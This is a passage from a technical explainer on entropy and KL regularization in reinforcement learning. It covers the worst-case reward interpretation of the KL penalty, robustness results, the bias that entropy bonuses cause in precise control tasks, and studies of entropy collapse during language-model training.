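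They then trained simulated robots with normally distributed actions, setting the standard deviation directly instead of adding a bonus. For two robots, Hopper and Walker, the best learning rate was ten times larger at a standard deviation of 1 than at 0.1. The more random policies also reached final rewards 2 to 8 times as high. Around one poor Hopper solution, the reward for a deterministic policy curved downwards along about 84 percent of sampled directions, as it would near a local peak. At a standard deviation of 1, it curved detectably downwards along almost none of them, and it rose steadily along a straight line in parameter space to a better solution.

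Randomness made little difference for a third robot, HalfCheetah, although its mechanics are similar. Each learning curve averaged only five runs, so the size of the gains is uncertain. Ahmed and colleagues scored every policy with its randomness switched off, so the gains came from randomness during training and did not require a random final policy.

### A more robust final policy

The robustness claim has an exact form. Imagine an adversary who sees the policy and then lowers the reward of each action a by Δ(a), where a negative Δ(a) raises it. For a single choice, the adversary must satisfy

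Σ_a π_ref(a) exp(Δ(a)/β) ≤ 1

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, derive this constraint from the KL penalty by convex duality. A shorter argument confirms it. For any Δ, the policy's average loss is

Σ_a π(a)Δ(a) = β KL(π‖π_ref) + β Σ_a π(a) log( π_ref(a) exp(Δ(a)/β) / π(a) )

An average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average. The last sum is therefore at most log Σ_a π_ref(a) exp(Δ(a)/β), which the constraint keeps at or below zero. The loss cannot exceed β KL(π‖π_ref), and the adversary achieves exactly that loss with

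Δ(a) = β log( π(a)/π_ref(a) )

The regularized objective is therefore the worst-case expected reward:

min_Δ E_π[ r(a) − Δ(a) ] = E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

The worst-case change to the reward lowers it for actions that the policy takes more often than the reference does, and raises it for the others. In problems with several steps, the same constraint applies in every state, and the worst-case return equals the regularized return.

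In the worked example with reference (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), rewards (0, 0.5, 1) and β = 0.5, the optimal policy is (0.28, 0.38, 0.34). Against this policy, the adversary raises the first reward by 0.38, lowers the second by 0.12 and lowers the third by 0.62. All three actions then earn 0.38, the soft value. This equality holds at every KL-regularized optimum, so the agent gains nothing by switching actions, as at an equilibrium of a game.

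The reward maximizer, which always takes the third action, has a worst case of 1 − 0.5 log 10 = −0.15. Always taking the regularized policy's most likely action, the second, has a worst case of −0.10. The guarantee of 0.38 holds for the random policy at this β, so annealing or removing the randomness loses it.

### Which disturbances the guarantee covers

The weight β and the reference determine the size of the adversary's set. The adversary can lower an action's reward by no more than β log(1/π_ref(a)). With four equally likely actions and β = 0.1, the limit is 0.139. At the same β, an action that the reference takes one time in a million can lose up to 1.38. This larger limit is the adversarial version of the protection against a wrong reward model described earlier.

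As β grows, the set expands towards all reward changes that do not lower the reference's average reward. As β approaches zero, it shrinks until the adversary can only raise rewards. At every β, the adversary cannot lower the average reward under the reference, so it must offset a loss on one action with a gain on another. The guarantee therefore does not cover a fault that lowers the reward for every move a robot makes.

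With a bare entropy bonus, there is no π_ref and the constraint becomes Σ_a exp(Δ(a)/β) ≤ 1, so no Δ(a) can be positive. With finitely many actions, the adversary can then only raise rewards, and the set it chooses from excludes the original reward. For example, if four actions all earn nothing, a uniform policy earns zero but scores 0.139 on the entropy-regularized objective at β = 0.1.

Earlier work concluded that entropy-regularized training is not robust for its own reward, and that a larger β may reduce robustness. Brekelmans and colleagues trace both odd conclusions to this missing reference policy. Using KL divergence from a uniform policy instead removes both. For a single choice, this change does not affect the optimal policy, only the constant that determines what return the score guarantees.

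None of this covers a change in the environment's behaviour, such as a slippery floor. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove a weaker result for that case. For an episode of T steps with positive rewards, they define a pessimistic reward

r̄(s, a) = (1/T) log r(s, a) + H(s′|s, a)

where the last term is the entropy of the next state. Maximizing r̄ with an entropy bonus maximizes a lower bound on the return that the original reward r gives under the worst allowed transitions. Training on r itself carries no such guarantee for r. The pessimistic reward also requires some knowledge of the environment's noise, unless the noise is the same everywhere and the entropy term can be dropped as a constant.

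The adversary can make large changes in a few states or small changes in many, within a budget. This budget is at least the policy's total entropy over the episode, so a more random policy is robust to larger changes. Eysenbach and Levine stress that the policy is robust only when β is relatively large.

The paper's example is a robot that learns to push a puck to a goal and then meets an obstacle that was absent in training. The random policy often goes around the obstacle, while the deterministic one almost always hits it. Strictly, the theorem covers only obstacles that leave some chance of passing through, because its measure of change becomes infinite if a movement that was possible in training becomes impossible.

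### Why precise tasks suffer

Robustness to altered rewards favours policies with many acceptable actions, but some tasks allow very few. Zhang and colleagues isolate this problem in a task with two decisions, where each action is a number between −1 and 1. A negative first action leads to a good state and a positive one to a bad state. In the good state, an action within 0.1 of zero earns 1 and any other loses 20. In the bad state, every action loses 1. The best policy is to go to the good state and then choose an action within 0.1 of zero.

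With β = 1 and γ = 0.99, the soft values seen from the first decision are

good state: 0.99 log( 0.2e + 1.8e^−20 ) = −0.603

bad state: 0.99 log( 2e^−1 ) = −0.304

The bad state has the higher soft value because the agent can act at random there and collect the full entropy bonus. The exact optimal policy leads there 57 percent of the time. Soft actor-critic did worse than that optimum, centring its normal distribution in the middle of the wrong half and sending almost every episode to the bad state, while PPO found the right policy. Soft actor-critic's learned values were −1.696 and −0.485, a larger gap than the exact one, so approximation added to the bias from the objective.

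The loss grows with the number of precise steps. If only a fraction f of the action range is acceptable, acting precisely forgoes an entropy bonus of β log(1/f) compared with acting at random. For a craft with four rotors, f = 0.1 for each rotor and β = 0.2, the loss is 1.84 per step, or 92 over 50 steps before discounting. A crashed or badly misplaced craft can get this bonus by acting at random without reducing its reward, because all its actions are equally useless. The effect is the same as the path counting described earlier, with a range of actions in place of a number of routes.

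Zhang and colleagues prove that such traps can make the bias arbitrarily bad. Starting from any decision problem with continuous actions, they insert an extra state before each possible next state. Some actions there continue to the original next state, and the rest end the episode. The width |A₁| of the first set, the width |A₂| of the second and the final reward determine the extra state's soft value:

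β log( |A₁| exp(Q₁/β) + |A₂| exp(Q₂/β) )

where Q₁ is the value of continuing and Q₂ the value of stopping. By choosing these quantities, a designer can make the entropy-regularized optimum follow any distribution over actions at the chosen state, without changing the policy that maximizes plain reward. Repeating the construction everywhere can give the regularized optimum the return of the worst original policy. The theorem concerns traps built for a known β, so it does not tell us how often real tasks contain them.

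### Results on control tasks

Zhang and colleagues looked for the effect in more realistic settings by comparing PPO and soft actor-critic on six simulated tasks, with five runs each. Soft actor-critic did worse than PPO on three tasks that demand precision: steering a vehicle along a track at high speed, flying a quadrotor along a path, and controlling a four-legged robot with eight joints. It did better on the other three: the wall task, Hopper, and Acrobot (a two-link arm that must swing upright and balance).

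On the quadrotor, soft actor-critic learned quickly when the program controlled only thrust and pitch. When the program had to set all four rotor speeds, soft actor-critic failed and PPO succeeded.

PPO and soft actor-critic differ in much more than entropy, so the comparison alone cannot identify the cause. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a second value network on the same data without the entropy term. In one state where the vehicle was about to leave the track, this network gave high values only to a small region of actions that would brake and steer it back. The soft values were highest for an action that took the vehicle further off course, because the soft actor-critic policy was highly random in the states that followed.

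They then modified soft actor-critic to use both networks. Their version, SAC-AdaEnt, samples several actions in a state and compares the two networks' values for them. If the values differ too much, the policy update uses the plain values for that state. They made the same change to soft Q-learning. The table gives mean scores (higher is better) and standard deviations.

| Algorithm | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
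|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, β = 0.2 | −2004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3484 ± 324 |
| Soft actor-critic, β tuned automatically | −1552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3285 ± 958 |
| Soft Q-learning | −2715 ± 453 | −6083 ± 1632 | 2998 ± 158 |
| Soft Q-learning with the same change | −2078 ± 267 | −4499 ± 864 | 3116 ± 25 |

The change helped both algorithms on both precise tasks. For soft actor-critic, the improvement is clearer on the quadrotor task, because the improvement on the vehicle task is smaller than the spread between runs. The modified algorithm also kept most of the original's advantages on other tasks, scoring 501.5 against the original's 502.0 on the wall task and −36 against −45 on Acrobot.

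In the flagged states, SAC-AdaEnt's policy update still rewards randomness in the current state but ignores the entropy of later states. The common shortcut of leaving entropy out of the value function ignores later entropy in every state, so on tasks like these its biased gradient can bring the policy closer to the one that maximizes reward.

### What tuning and annealing can repair

Lowering β fixes the problem in the two-decision example. The two states have equal soft values at β = 0.87, and at β = 0.2 the exact optimum goes to the bad state only once in 2,000 episodes. But no positive β is safe for every task because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, rescaling the rewards along with β recreates the problem.

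Automatic tuning was less reliable. It raised the vehicle score, lowered the quadrotor and Hopper scores, and never beat PPO on the three precise tasks. The method uses one β for all states and targets an average entropy, but a task may need exact actions at a few critical moments and tolerate randomness the rest of the time. An entropy target low enough for the critical moments removes useful exploration elsewhere.

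Zhang and colleagues did not test annealing β. Annealing would eventually remove the bias in the objective, and it worked in Ahmed and colleagues' grid. But a vehicle that spends early training far from the track collects little data about staying on it, so a slow schedule might leave the policy with poor value estimates when β becomes small.

### One good token among 100,000

The effect is larger for language models because they choose each token from a very large vocabulary. Suppose one of 100,000 tokens earns 1 and the rest earn 0. With an entropy bonus at β = 0.1, the good token has a weight of e^10, or about 22,000, and the others total 99,999, so the optimal policy chooses the good token only 18 percent of the time. Raising this to 99 percent requires lowering β to 0.062.

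A KL penalty avoids the problem if the reference already gives the right token a high probability. If that probability is one half, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 produces the token more than 99.99 percent of the time. Splitting the weight between the KL penalty and an entropy bonus, 0.05 each, lowers this to 98.6 percent if the reference spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other tokens, because the entropy bonus flattens the reference.

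The entropy bonus outweighs the reward more easily as responses get longer. There are ten billion possible two-token responses, and if exactly one is right, the entropy-regularized optimum at β = 0.1 produces it about twice in a million attempts. For a response of 1,000 tokens, the bonus for random text can reach 11,500β. Even at β = 0.01 that is 115, far more than the reward of 1 for a correct answer. Averaging the entropy over tokens instead of summing it reduces the maximum to 0.115, so a coefficient is hard to interpret without knowing whether the software sums or averages.

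Restricting the bonus to plausible tokens helps much more than modestly reducing β. If the bonus counted only 20 candidates for each choice, the good token in the first example would receive 99.9 percent of the probability at β = 0.1. Jiang and colleagues' 2025 method, SIREN, uses this idea. According to Jia and colleagues, it limits the entropy term to the most probable tokens and to positions where the model is uncertain, and it keeps entropy near a chosen level instead of maximizing it.

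### Entropy collapse in language-model training

During reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, a model's entropy often falls quickly and its accuracy then stops improving. Researchers call this entropy collapse, and many have tried to prevent it by raising entropy. Low entropy could plausibly cause the plateau, since a model that always writes the same solution cannot discover a better one, but successful learning also lowers entropy. For example, a policy that starts out giving ten answers equal probability and learns to always give the right one loses 2.3 nats of entropy while its accuracy rises from 10 to 100 percent.

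Jia and colleagues tested the link with three runs of Qwen3-8B. One used ordinary GRPO throughout. The other two added an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.01 for the first 500 steps, one in the loss and the other in the reward, then continued with ordinary GRPO for another 500. Both bonuses raised entropy. Accuracy in these two runs at first lagged behind the ordinary run and caught up after the bonus ended, but neither run plateaued higher.

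A temporary bonus can have a lasting benefit only if it leads training to a better region, as it did in Ahmed and colleagues' grid. It apparently did not do so here, but the experiment tried only one coefficient on one model, and Jia and colleagues say that other interventions on entropy might still work.

More selective methods gave mixed results. In 2025, Cui and colleagues proposed Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which restrain updates on the tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy. Jia and colleagues compared DAPO-based versions of both with DAPO itself, a variant of GRPO. The table gives average scores over five mathematics and physics tests, as mean accuracy for Qwen and pass@8 for Llama.

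| Method | Qwen3-8B | Llama3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 61.9% | 24.0% |
| Clip-Cov | 58.0% | 23.3% |
| KL-Cov | 61.1% | 25.1% |

Clip-Cov did worse than DAPO on both models, and KL-Cov helped slightly on one. Jia and colleagues also argue that averaging makes the connection between entropy and accuracy look stronger than it is. The average curves match well across 12 runs, but individual methods follow quite different entropy paths.

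Their own method, reward budgeting, leaves entropy alone and changes the reward. It divides a total reward of 1 among the correct responses to each prompt, so if four of eight responses are correct, each earns a quarter. For right-or-wrong rewards and fresh samples, before any clipping, the expected update with eight responses per prompt is the gradient of

Σ_{m=1}^{7} ( 1 − (1 − p)^m ) / m

where p is the success rate. Each term is pass@m divided by m, so the method trains for a weighted mixture of pass@1 to pass@7 and puts less pressure on prompts that the model already solves.

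Adding reward budgeting to six training methods raised their average scores by 3.2 to 6.7 percentage points on Qwen and 2.9 to 5.8 on Llama. Some of the tests are small. For example, a ten-point gain on the 2024 AIME means three more problems solved out of 30. On Qwen, entropy was mostly lower with reward budgeting than without it, so the higher accuracy did not depend on keeping the policy more random.
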